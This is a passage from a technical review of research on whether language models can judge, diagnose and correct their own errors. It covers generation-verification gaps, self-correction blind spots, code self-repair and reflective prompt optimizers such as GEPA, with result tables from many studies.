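Revision mixes judgement with repair, so a cleaner test of judgement is to let the model choose among answers it has already written. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had each model write 128 answers to every question and then judge each one. They discarded the answers that the model rated poorly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers that remain minus the accuracy of all the answers:

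$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{kept}} - A_{\text{all}}$$

A gap of zero means that the model's judgement was no better than discarding answers at random.

A simple case shows what the gap depends on. Suppose that a share $a$ of the answers to a question are right, and that the model accepts a share $p$ of the right answers and a share $q$ of the wrong ones. The accuracy after filtering is

$$A_{\text{kept}} = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + (1-a)\,q}$$

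which exceeds $a$ whenever $p$ exceeds $q$. With $p=0.8$ and $q=0.5$, accuracy rises from 40% to 51.6%, a gap of 11.6 points. A model with the same judgement that starts at 90% rises only to 93.5%, a gap of 3.5 points, because it has fewer wrong answers to discard.

Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score. When models reasoned in writing before scoring each answer, the relative gap on GSM8K and MATH rose steadily with pretraining compute, the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. They conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of this compute, at a different rate for each model family. The smallest models, including Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, had gaps at or below zero with nearly every method of asking for a judgement.

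The absolute gap showed no such trend. When an answer had to pass three kinds of check, the gap was 3.1 points for the Qwen-2 model with 0.5 billion weights, 7.6 for 1.5 billion, 5.5 for 7 billion and 3.7 for 72 billion.

The relative gap can rise with a model's accuracy even if its judgement doesn't improve. In the example above, the gap is 19% for the model that starts at 40% accuracy and 35% for the one that starts at 90%, although both judge equally well. Some of the increase with compute could therefore reflect the higher accuracy of larger models rather than better judgement.

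A second experiment avoids this problem. Song and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the model that judged them, and larger judges produced larger gaps. When they kept the judge fixed and changed the model that wrote the answers, larger writers produced smaller gaps, presumably because their errors were harder to spot. In self-refinement, the same model writes and judges. A stronger model is a better judge, but it also has to find subtler mistakes, so its advantage over a weak model is smaller than it would be if both judged the same answers.

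On some tasks the gap nearly vanishes for every model. Song and colleagues tested four Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The largest answered 41.5% correctly, but no model gained as much as one point by filtering. Their explanation is that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. For example, a model that never learned the date of a battle can't recognise the right date among its guesses.

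A task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a filled sudoku grid, for example, is much easier than filling one. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2-72B raised its score from 8.8% to 25.8% by filtering its own answers, but the 7B model, which started at 2.1%, gained nothing, and neither did the smaller models. Song and colleagues guess that most models were trained on plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus, so only the largest could work out how to check them.

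### Choosing the best of four answers

In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test and drew a more pessimistic conclusion. They had 14 models each write several answers to a question, typically four, and then pick the best. They compared the score of the chosen answer with that of a randomly drawn one. The tasks were GSM8K, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended instructions.

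Only two of the comparisons showed a statistically significant advantage for choosing, and both were on trivia, where Llama-2-70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1. The untuned Llama-2-7B scored 20.2% with the answers it chose, far below the 37.1% for answers picked at random. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing among their answers than at producing them.

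The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On mathematics, both found gains of a few points at best for most large models, and no gain or a loss for many small ones. The test by Jiang and colleagues also leaves less room for a gain, because choosing among four answers can't help when all are right or all are wrong. GPT-4 Turbo scored 93.6% on GSM8K with an answer picked at random, so its gain of 0.7 points may be a poor measure of its judgement. Jiang and colleagues also used "no advantage" as their null hypothesis, and failing to reject it doesn't show that it is true.

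They report that stronger models tended to choose better. Choosing improved the scores of the largest Llama-3 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on nearly every task, though by small margins. Size alone didn't guarantee an improvement. Among the chat versions of Llama-2, choosing lowered the GSM8K score by 2.8 points for the 7B model, 5.5 for the 13B model and 5.9 for the 70B model.

In one variation, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong options with ones that were easier to rule out, such as the right answer to a different trivia question or a number 100 times too large. The models then chose much more accurately. So they could handle the format of the task, but they struggled to reject their own errors because those errors were plausible.

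### Errors in the user's message and in the model's own answer

A model may also overlook an error that it is able to recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, for instance that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer is at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. Tsui counted how often the model reached the right answer in each condition.

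The self-correction blind spot is the share of this success that disappears when the error moves into the model's own reply:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

Across 14 open models without reasoning training and three sets of questions, it averaged 64.5%. The effect appeared even on trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. On these questions, the models reached the right answer 91.0% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 49.9% when it was in their own reply.

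The size of the effect varies widely. The next table covers math problems with genuine errors from earlier model-written solutions.

| Model | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.9% | 24.6% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 71.0% | 45.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.5% | 25.4% | 64% |
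| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 15.4% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.6% | 14.1% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 8.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1% | 2.0% | 89% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 49.6% | 1.6% | 97% |

Model strength partly explains these differences. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have small blind spots and high accuracy in both conditions. But Qwen2.5-72B does no better than a model a tenth of its size, and Qwen3-32B does worse than Qwen3-14B. A small blind spot isn't always a good sign, since Llama-3.3-70B has the smallest one in the table partly because it did poorly even with the user's errors.

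Training seems to matter more than size. Tsui counted correction words, such as "wait" and "however", in the examples that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. The typical example had none in the ordinary sets, but 30 and 170 in two sets written by reasoning models. Further training on just 5,306 examples written by reasoning models removed 76% of Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot, and models with full reasoning training had little or no blind spot.

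When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-14B's accuracy over the three sets of questions rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it scored in reasoning mode. The models were already able to correct these errors but often didn't unless prompted.

This makes the blind spot less of an obstacle to self-refinement than it appears from the headline figure. A refinement loop prompts the model to review its answer instead of relying on it to interrupt itself, and that prompt probably has some of the same effect as adding "Wait".

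Tsui also tested errors that the models had really made, taking wrong answers written by three small models and showing each model its own errors as if they came from a user. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B, which corrected 57.6% of the planted errors in the table, corrected 6.4% of its own on one set of math problems. A planted error often concerns something the model knows, while a model's own errors tend to occur where it lacks knowledge or skill. For these small models, then, removing the blind spot would still leave about nine in ten of their errors uncorrected.

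### A small model reviews 64 problems

*Self-refinement*, by the blogger tingerwu (2026), demonstrates a single refinement loop on 64 math problems with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small model without chat training. The model saw its first answer, wrote a critique and then wrote a revised answer, with no label at any stage.

One problem is to find how many divisors of 252 are even. Since 252 = 2² × 3² × 7, an even divisor contains one or two factors of 2, up to two factors of 3 and at most one 7, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. The model first answered 12, with no working. When it critiqued that answer, it listed the divisors, counted 21 and 63 as even, and got 13. It then gave 13 as its revised answer. The only error came from the critique, which was longer and looked more like mathematics than the original answer.

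Over all 64 problems, the model had 6 right answers at first and 8 after revision. It fixed 4 of its 58 wrong answers and broke 2 of its 6 right ones. In the accounting formula, the initial accuracy is 6/64, the fix rate is 4/58 (6.9%) and the break rate is 2/6 (33.3%):

$$\frac{58}{64}\times\frac{4}{58} - \frac{6}{64}\times\frac{2}{6} = \frac{4}{64} - \frac{2}{64} = \frac{2}{64}$$

This is a gain of 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from −4.7 to 10.9, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The model's accuracy rose even though its break rate was almost five times its fix rate, because so few of its initial answers were right. At an initial accuracy of 50%, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy by 13 points.

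One of the four fixes changed only the answer's format. The model had correctly given a probability as 1/10 but hadn't put it in the required box, and the grading program read the answer as 10. The critique marked the answer correct, and the revision put it in the box. If that answer counts as right from the start, the model went from 7 right answers to 8, with 3 fixed and 2 broken.

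## Whether its explanation of the error is correct

A model that learns its answer is wrong still has to work out why. Its explanation can be specific but mistaken, such as when it identifies a correct step as the error, or so vague that it would fit almost any error. Someone has to read the explanations to judge whether they are correct, and most studies that do this are small.

### Logic games from a law-school test

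In *Lost in the Logic*, Malik (2024) hand-graded explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The questions were "logic games" from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each game gives a set of rules and asks which of five options follows from them. Malik used 43 questions that mostly involve sorting people or things into two groups, such as those on a team and those off it.

In one of them, a company selects three of seven workers for a project, and one of the three leads it. Quinn and Ruiz can each take part only as the leader, Smith can take part only if Taylor does, and Wells can't take part with Ruiz or Verma. The question is who must take part if Taylor doesn't. Without Taylor, Smith is out too. At most one of Quinn and Ruiz can take part, so at least two members must come from Verma, Wells and Xue. Verma and Wells can't both take part, so Xue must.

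GPT-4 first answered Wells. Malik told it only that this was wrong, and asked it to name a specific logical error and make a new plan. (Asking for a high-level plan, as in Reflexion, had not led to successful revisions.) GPT-4 suggested that it had misread the rule about Wells and overlooked that Wells and Ruiz can't both take part. It then received the question again, with this reflection but without its old answer, and chose Xue.

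Malik counted the diagnosis as correct. It identifies the right rule, but the actual mistake was treating a rule about whom Wells excludes as proof that Wells must take part. GPT-4 stated this clearly only in its revised answer.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 9 of 43 (21%) | 19 of 43 (44%) |
| Errors fixed | 11 of 34 (32%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Right in the end | 20 of 43 (47%) | 30 of 43 (70%) |
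| Errors that blind guessing would fix | 8.5 of 34 (25%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |

GPT-4 fixed a larger share of its errors, but GPT-3.5 had more errors to fix, so both models gained 11 questions, or about 26 points. GPT-3.5 also did barely better than chance. Someone who knows that one option is wrong and guesses among the other four will be right 25% of the time. That person would match or beat GPT-3.5's result about 21% of the time and GPT-4's about 2% of the time.

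Even GPT-4's result doesn't show that its reflections helped, because Malik didn't compare it with a second attempt made without them. The revision prompt left out the old answer, and the sampling settings allowed the output to vary, so each revision was partly a fresh try. If all 43 questions were equally hard for GPT-4, a fresh try would succeed about 44% of the time, close to the 46% it achieved. The questions it missed were presumably harder than average, so a fresh try would probably succeed less often than that, but retrying could still account for much of the gain.

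The hand grading is therefore more informative than the scores. Whenever GPT-4's reflection identified the faulty deduction, its revised answer was right. GPT-3.5 identified the specific mistake in 43% of its reflections, or about 15 of 34. But it fixed only 11 errors, some of them after vague reflections, so it must have identified at least four mistakes without fixing them.

GPT-3.5 often wrote much the same vague reflection, that it hadn't fully considered the conditions and should check every option against all of them. This is true of almost any failed logic puzzle, so it doesn't identify the particular error, though it may have made the model a little more careful. Malik graded both the reflections and the revisions, and knowing which revisions succeeded may have influenced the grades for the reflections.

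A model can write a vague explanation of its error even when it is shown the reference answer. In *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) showed PaLM 2 its wrong answers next to the reference answers and asked why it had made the mistakes. In one example, PaLM 2 had named the 180th meridian as the one that crosses Europe, Africa and several other regions. In its explanation, it correctly noted that this meridian runs mainly through the Pacific, but most of the text is about misinformation and fact-checking. It also didn't question the reference answer, the Cimarron meridian, which is actually a surveying line in Oklahoma.

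### Swapping in a better explanation

In the LSAT study, GPT-3.5 often misdiagnosed its errors and sometimes failed to use a correct diagnosis. One way to separate these weaknesses is to keep the solver and replace only its explanations. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) did this for programming.

The solver writes a program, and the loop runs it on a set of tests. If the program fails, a critic receives it with the error message and explains what went wrong. The solver then uses the explanation to write a repaired program. In one condition the solver is its own critic, and in the other the critic is a stronger model. The solver, its faulty programs and the tests stay the same, so a higher rate of successful repairs should come from the explanations. One small difference is that a solver acting as its own critic writes the explanation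 and the repair in a single response.

| Test | Solver | Critic | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code Llama 13B | itself | 9.1% |
| HumanEval | Code Llama 13B | GPT-3.5 | 20.1% |
| HumanEval | Code Llama 13B | GPT-4 | 39.3% |
| APPS (harder problems) | Code Llama 13B | itself | 1.1% |
| APPS | Code Llama 13B | GPT-3.5 | 2.2% |
| APPS | GPT-3.5 | itself | 4.7% |
| APPS | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 11.5% |

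A stronger critic at least doubled the success rate in every comparison. The weaker solvers could evidently repair many programs whose errors they couldn't diagnose. With GPT-4's explanations, Code Llama's rate on HumanEval more than quadrupled, but stayed below the 49.6% that GPT-4 achieved on its own programs.

On APPS, GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's explanations did slightly better than GPT-4 alone, which repaired 10.8%. GPT-3.5 may still have been worse at writing repairs, since the programs GPT-4 got wrong were presumably for harder problems. On programming competition problems, the hardest category, GPT-3.5 repaired only 3.3% with GPT-4's explanations, while GPT-4 repaired 8.6%.

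These gains may not come from better diagnosis alone, because a critic that recommends a different algorithm also supplies part of the solution, which the solver might never have thought of. The swap shows that the content of the explanation matters, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from locating the error.

Olausson and colleagues compared repairing programs with writing new ones from scratch, giving both methods the same budget of programs. On APPS, when each model explained its own errors, repair gave GPT-3.5 marginal gains at best over fresh attempts and GPT-4 relative gains of up to 8%. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations, GPT-3.5's repairs beat fresh attempts at every budget.

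GPT-4's own explanations could be improved too. The researchers took 40 faulty programs by GPT-4 and asked 16 people, mostly graduate students, to explain the faults. Two people explained each program, and GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. With its own explanations, 33.3% of the repairs passed the tests, compared with 52.6% with the human ones. A few extreme cases don't account for the gap, since the human explanations led to more successful repairs on 20 programs and GPT-4's on 5, with ties on the other 15. However, the participants had an advantage because they could read two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own.

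Olausson and colleagues also read all the explanations and found that 32 of GPT-4's 80 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the participants' 80. The participants expressed uncertainty in 7 explanations, and GPT-4 in none.

In one case, GPT-4 misdiagnosed the error in a program that counts votes. The winner only needs more votes than any other candidate, but the program required more than half of all votes. GPT-4 said that the program should also accept exactly half. This explanation is specific and points to the right line, but it misses the fault. In the test case, the winner has 4 of 11 votes, so the program would still fail after the suggested change.

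### Right answers after wrong explanations

In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) needed written corrections to train smaller models. The critic had to identify the incorrect step in a math solution, explain the error and complete the solution correctly. They rated a correction as poor if it misidentified the incorrect step or gave an unreasonable explanation. They rated 4 of 50 corrections that GPT-4 wrote for Llama-2-70B's errors on GSM8K as poor, compared with nearly half of 20 corrections by GPT-3.5. The samples are small and may not cover comparable errors, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

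A right answer is weak evidence of a right explanation, as one of the poor corrections shows. Tom, Tim and Paul have 152 photos in total. Tim has 52, which is 100 fewer than the total, and Paul has 62, which is 10 more than Tim, so Tom has 38. The original solution correctly calculated 152 − 100 = 52 but gave this as Tom's number. GPT-4 blamed the subtraction, claiming that "100 less than the total" is different from "the total minus 100", but still arrived at 38. A loop that checks only the final answer would count this as a successful reflection.

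An and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 could correct different models' errors on MATH. It reached the right answer for 37.5% of Llama-2-70B's wrong solutions and 26.9% of GPT-3.5's, but for only 8.0% of its own (217 of 2,696). GPT-4 did the correcting in each case, so the difference must come from the errors. An and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's errors come from harder problems.

This affects the LSAT study too, where GPT-4's 24 errors were probably harder to explain than GPT-3.5's 34. The gap between 46% and 32% may therefore understate how much better GPT-4 explains errors. *RealCritic*, a 2025 benchmark, tests models' critiques of their own answers separately from their critiques of other models' answers.

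### Trying again without an explanation

*ReflectEvo* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison missing from the LSAT study. Four models retried the questions they had got wrong, either directly or after writing a reflection. They were told only that their answer was incorrect. The table shows the gain in accuracy without a reflection and then with one.

| Gain in points, without → with reflection | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B | Mistral-22B |
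|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 8.6 → 6.0 | 22.0 → 14.4 | 2.4 → 5.4 | 16.4 → 15.6 |
| MATH | 0.6 → 1.6 | 8.8 → 7.8 | 1.4 → 1.0 | 8.8 → 5.4 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 15.6 → 17.4 | 4.8 → 6.8 | 2.6 → 3.2 | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| BIG-bench (mixed tasks) | 14.2 → 12.8 | 19.0 → 16.4 | 7.2 → 7.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that large models gain more from reflection than small ones. The larger model of each pair gained more with reflection in seven of the eight comparisons, but most of that advantage was also there without reflection. On average over the four tests, writing a reflection changed the gain by −0.3 points for Llama-3-8B, −2.3 for Llama-3-70B, +1.0 for Mistral-7B and −0.9 for Mistral-22B. The larger models were better at second attempts, and the explanations of their errors seem to have added nothing.

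Good explanations could still help. On LogiQA, Llama-3-8B scored 38.8% on a second attempt without reflections, slightly less with its own reflections (36.2%), and clearly more with reflections by GPT-4o (46.2%). As with the programming swaps, GPT-4o may have supplied part of the solution along with the diagnosis.

Training Llama-3-8B on its own successful reflections raised its score to as much as 49.4%. Better diagnosis may not account for most of this gain, because training on questions and answers alone raised the model's first-attempt score from 30.2% to 46.6%.

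Two more papers found that reflections by open models rarely led to a correction. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) reports that when researchers forced models to reflect on wrong answers, most models corrected fewer than 5% of them. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected more, but still fewer than 10%. In *ReFlect* (2026), more than 90% of the reflections by a Qwen and a Llama model were stock statements that there were no issues and the work was on track. Reflection changed an answer in 1 of 60 runs with Qwen and in none of 60 with Llama. But these two models reflected at fixed intervals, without being told of an error, so they may not have noticed their mistakes.

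### Stronger models on an open-ended task

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested eight of the strongest models of their time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. The models had to invent or find trick questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short psychological test, without copying any from its published versions. The test's best-known question asks for the price of a ball, given that the ball and a bat add up to $1.10 and that the bat is a dollar more expensive. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the right one is 5 cents.

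Only 59 of the first 256 questions met the rules. Each model then explained why its other questions had failed and wrote itself advice in three forms: keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions. It retried with each form of advice, and once with none. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Retrying without advice worked about as well as using the keywords or the instructions. The explanations did somewhat better overall, but their advantage wasn't statistically significant for six of the eight models.

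When a second attempt failed, it had the same kind of fault as the first in 85% of cases. Random matching alone would give about 75%, because a few kinds of fault were very common. The repeat rate was 89% after a plain retry and 84% to 85% after written advice, so the advice seems to have prevented few repeated mistakes.

Stronger models showed no clear sign of diagnosing their errors better. Llama-3.3-70B and o3 both started at 25%, and rose to 52% and 48% respectively. Based on the per-model scores, the five reasoning models gained 21.6 points on average, as did the three others. But with only eight sessions per model, the test could easily miss a moderate difference. Three language models judged the questions, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with human ones, so some of the "errors" that models had to explain may not have been errors.

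GPT-4's clear lead over GPT-3.5 in explaining errors therefore doesn't reappear among these models, although GPT-4o's explanations still helped Llama-3-8B much more than its own did. These results may not apply to the much stronger models released since.

A fluent explanation can still be wrong. For example, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It reasoned that the riddle was widely known but not part of the Cognitive Reflection Test, although it is one of the test's standard questions. On its second attempt, it gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's original questions when asked, so o4-mini probably had the information for a correct diagnosis but didn't use it.

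## Turning explanations of errors into a better prompt

A correct explanation of an error may be enough to fix one answer. To refine a prompt, the critic also has to turn a few explained failures into an instruction that helps on unseen questions. The instruction has to be broad enough to apply often but specific enough to give the solver new information.

The formula for gains and losses gives an idea of how narrow is too narrow. Suppose that a rule addresses a share $s$ of the solver's errors and repairs a share $r$ of those, while the longer prompt breaks a share $b$ of the right answers. With an initial accuracy of $a$, accuracy changes by

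$$(1-a)\,s\,r - a\,b$$

Suppose a solver is right 70% of the time, and a rule repairs half of the errors it addresses but breaks 1% of the right answers. If the rule addresses 10% of all errors, the solver gains 1.5 percentage points and loses 0.7. If it addresses only 1% of them, the solver gains 0.15 points and still loses 0.7. A critic given only a handful of failures can't easily distinguish these two cases.

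### How GEPA writes and tests a new prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a prompt optimizer of that name, the one that the DSPy guide describes. It splits the labelled practice questions into two sets. One supplies failures to learn from, and the other, the validation set, serves to compare prompts. The search begins with a pool that contains only the initial prompt, and each round has five steps:

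1. The program picks a parent prompt from the pool.
2. The solver answers three practice questions with it. The program saves the trace of each attempt (the reasoning, the tool calls and their results), a score and written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. The critic reads the parent prompt, the traces and the feedback, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The solver answers the same three questions with the revised prompt. Unless the score improves, the program discards the revision.
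5. A revision that passes joins the pool, and the solver answers the whole validation set with it.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set. If a system uses several prompts, for instance one for searching and one for answering, GEPA revises them in turn.

A search that always revises the best prompt so far tends to get stuck on variations of it, so GEPA also keeps prompts that do best on particular validation questions. Suppose that prompt A gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right, prompt B gets 1 and 4 right, and prompt C gets only 2 right. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question. A is among the best on three questions and B on two, so GEPA picks A to revise with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. New prompts can therefore still build on whatever in B's wording helps with question 4.

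One of GEPA's prompts shows what a useful generalisation can look like. In the HotpotQA system, the model searches Wikipedia once with the question itself and then writes a second query. The initial prompt for that query only names the inputs and the output. The prompt that GEPA evolved for GPT-4.1 mini adds a rule that applies to questions on any subject. It explains that the first search often covers only one of the things involved, and that the second query should look for the missing ones. It also includes an example, presumably left over from a failure, in which the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region. The second query should then name the region, such as the Madeira archipelago.

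### GEPA's gains with a small model and a larger one

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and on GPT-4.1 mini. One of their benchmarks, HoVer, tests whether a system can find the articles needed to check a claim. In another, PUPA, a model must get help from an outside model without revealing the user's personal details. A third, IFBench, tests whether answers follow precise constraints, such as using a word at least three times.

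| Score before → after | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 → 62.3 | 38.0 → 69.0 |
| HoVer | 35.3 → 52.3 | 46.3 → 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 → 91.9 | 78.6 → 94.5 |
| IFBench | 36.9 → 38.6 | 47.8 → 52.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 → 32.0 | 49.3 → 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 → 52.0 | 58.2 → 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 → 54.8 | 53.0 → 65.2 |

Qwen3 8B gained 9.6 points from its own analysis of its failures. Agrawal and colleagues describe its prompts as optimized both for that model and with it, and they count the reflection calls for each of the two models separately. The gain is evidence against any fixed minimum size for self-refinement above 8 billion weights. Llama-2-70B, which is almost nine times as large, lost 11 points when it searched for its own prompt with OPRO.

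The model's strength still seems to matter. GPT-4.1 mini gained more than Qwen3 8B on five of the six tasks. On average, it gained 26% of the points it had been missing, while Qwen3 8B gained 18%.

The feedback also gave the critics a lot of help. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where Qwen3 8B gained most, it listed the documents that the system still hadn't found. This list identified the error and partly explained it, so the critic mainly had to write a rule.

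Agrawal and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that Qwen3 8B had written, unchanged. These prompts raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2 points it gained from its own prompts. They worked better than its own on HoVer. They did worst on mathematics, adding 3.3 points on AIME, where GPT-4.1 mini's own prompt added 10.0. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that a small model can write generally useful instructions. The result may even understate Qwen3 8B's ability to write such prompts, because it wrote them after analyzing its own failures, not GPT-4.1 mini's.

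The search method mattered as much as the critic. With Qwen3 8B on four of the tasks, GEPA gained 12.4 points on average. The gain was only 6.1 points when the program always revised the best prompt so far, and 5.1 with the kind of search that Pryzant and colleagues used. Prompts written by Qwen3 8B also worked better on GPT-4.1 mini than those from TextGrad, an older method in which GPT-4.1 mini was its own critic and gained 6.1 points. A weak result from one loop may therefore be due more to a poor search than to a poor critic.

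A bad prompt can still pass validation. An optional step in GEPA merges two prompts from the pool, which raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by another 1.1 points but lowered Qwen3 8B's by 2.5. Most of that loss came from IFBench, where the merged prompt scored 28.2, compared with 36.9 for the initial prompt. The constraints in the IFBench test don't occur among the practice questions, so a prompt can score best on the validation set by fitting constraints that the test doesn't use. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the merging settings, which were the same for both models, didn't suit Qwen3 8B.

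The gain of 10 points on AIME looks less reliable than the others. In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026) ran GEPA with the same solver, practice problems from the same years and the same 30 test problems. Their critic was the stronger GPT-4.1, yet accuracy rose only from 47.1% to 49.1%. Their figure is more precise than that of Agrawal and colleagues because they had the solver answer each test problem 64 times instead of five. However, they used a different starting prompt and ran the search only once, so some of the gap may come from the search itself.

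### Changing the critic and keeping the solver

When one model is both critic and solver, a larger gain could come from writing better instructions or from using them better. Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, kept GPT-4.1 as the solver and varied the model that rewrites its prompt. In their own method, Reflective Prompt Tuning, the solver answers the entire practice set. The program then collects explanations of the failures and groups them into recurring kinds in a report. The rewriting model works from this report and those from all earlier rounds.

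They compared it with GEPA and two other optimizers: ACE, which builds up a list of strategies, and MIPRO, which searches over instructions and worked examples. The table gives the average gain on HotpotQA, LiveBench-Math and Formula, a set of numerical problems from a specialised field.

| Model that rewrites the prompt | Reflective Prompt Tuning | GEPA | ACE | MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.3 | 8.3 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
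| GPT-5-mini | 6.5 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.7 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 5.7 |

With Reflective Prompt Tuning, using GPT-5 as the critic produced almost twice the gain of using GPT-5-mini. With GEPA, the choice of critic hardly mattered. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues explain that in their method the rewriting model has the difficult task of working out from a long history which failures persist and which edits helped. GEPA's critic only has to respond to three attempts, and the program tests whatever it writes. So a strong critic helps more when the procedure leaves more of the work to the critic.

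The result for GPT-5 depends heavily on Formula, where its prompt scored 84.0% and GPT-5-mini's scored 74.0%. The gaps on the other two tasks were three and four points. All four rewriting models are capable, so GEPA's similar scores across them don't show that a really weak critic would do as well.

*P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stranger result. It combfines GEPA with training, so the solver's weights also change. During training, GEPA evolves prompts for the mathematics problems that the model still mostly fails. The model solves some of them with these prompts, and training then makes it more likely to produce the same solutions without any prompt. The solver was Qwen3-4B, and the critic was either Qwen3-4B as it was before this training or the much stronger Kimi-K2.

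After the first round of prompt evolution, the two versions still had the same weights and the same hard problems. On held-out hard problems, Kimi-K2's prompts averaged 24.4% and Qwen3-4B's averaged 16.2%. Their best prompts scored 31.7% and 26.7%, respectively. By the end of training, however, the version that had learned from Kimi-K2's prompts scored 57.9% across six benchmarks, while the version that had learned from its own prompts scored 64.2%.

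Lu and colleagues argue that Kimi-K2's prompts led the small model to correct answers through reasoning it wouldn't have produced by itself. Solutions so different from its usual output are harder for it to learn, so training transferred less of the benefit to the model. With prompts it wrote itself, the small model solved fewer problems, but its solutions were closer to what it could already do.

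The explanation is plausible, but the scores don't test it directly, and the 6.3-point gap is an extreme case. Lu and colleagues made the same comparison in ten training set-ups. The model's own critic did better in nine of them, typically by about one point, and Kimi-K2 did better in the tenth by 2.8 points. Some of the variation is probably noise. On one training set, ordinary training without evolved prompts scored 60.5% with six attempts per problem and 56.4% with eight, although more attempts should, if anything, raise the score.

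The reversal matters only when the prompt will be removed. In prompt refinement the solver keeps the prompt, so the relevant figures are those from before training, where the stronger critic clearly did better.

### Whether critics respond to the actual errors

A strong critic could write a better prompt because it knows more about the task, without learning anything from the failures. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, using GPT-4 as the critic and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B as solvers. They compared several methods within the same search, so that the methods differed only in how they wrote new prompts. On many of the tasks, paraphrasing the current prompts worked about as well as analysing errors.

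Ma and colleagues then had GPT-4 explain mistakes that Llama-2-70B hadn't made. They changed Llama-2-70B's recorded answers on the practice questions and drew the "failures" from this altered record. The resulting prompts did about as well as those from real errors on three of four tasks, and slightly worse on the fourth, counting objects. GPT-4's feedback was also much the same whatever errors it was given, and was repetitive from one round to the next. Ma and colleagues conclude that the feedback mostly restated GPT-4's prior beliefs about the task.

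GPT-4 was one of the strongest models of the time, so this habit is not limited to weak critics. Melcer and colleagues got a similar result from Claude 3.7 Sonnet using false reference answers. If the pattern holds more widely, stronger models may gain more for a different reason. They may have better general beliefs about how to do a task, even if they read the errors no more carefully.

Ma and colleagues also found that even when GPT-4's reflection led to a meaningful change in the prompt, the new wording sometimes didn't suit the solver. They put this down partly to the solvers, which followed instructions unpredictably.

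Newer critics' edits seem to depend more on the errors, at least on some tasks. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues sorted the failures described to GPT-5 and the edits it then made into ten kinds each, and counted which edits followed which failures. On HotpotQA, failures to connect facts from several articles were more often followed by edits about tracing relations between them, but edits about the exact form of the answer came after nearly every kind of failure. On Formula, many kinds of failure were followed by the same few safeguards. These are only associations, since several kinds of failure and edit can occur in the same round.

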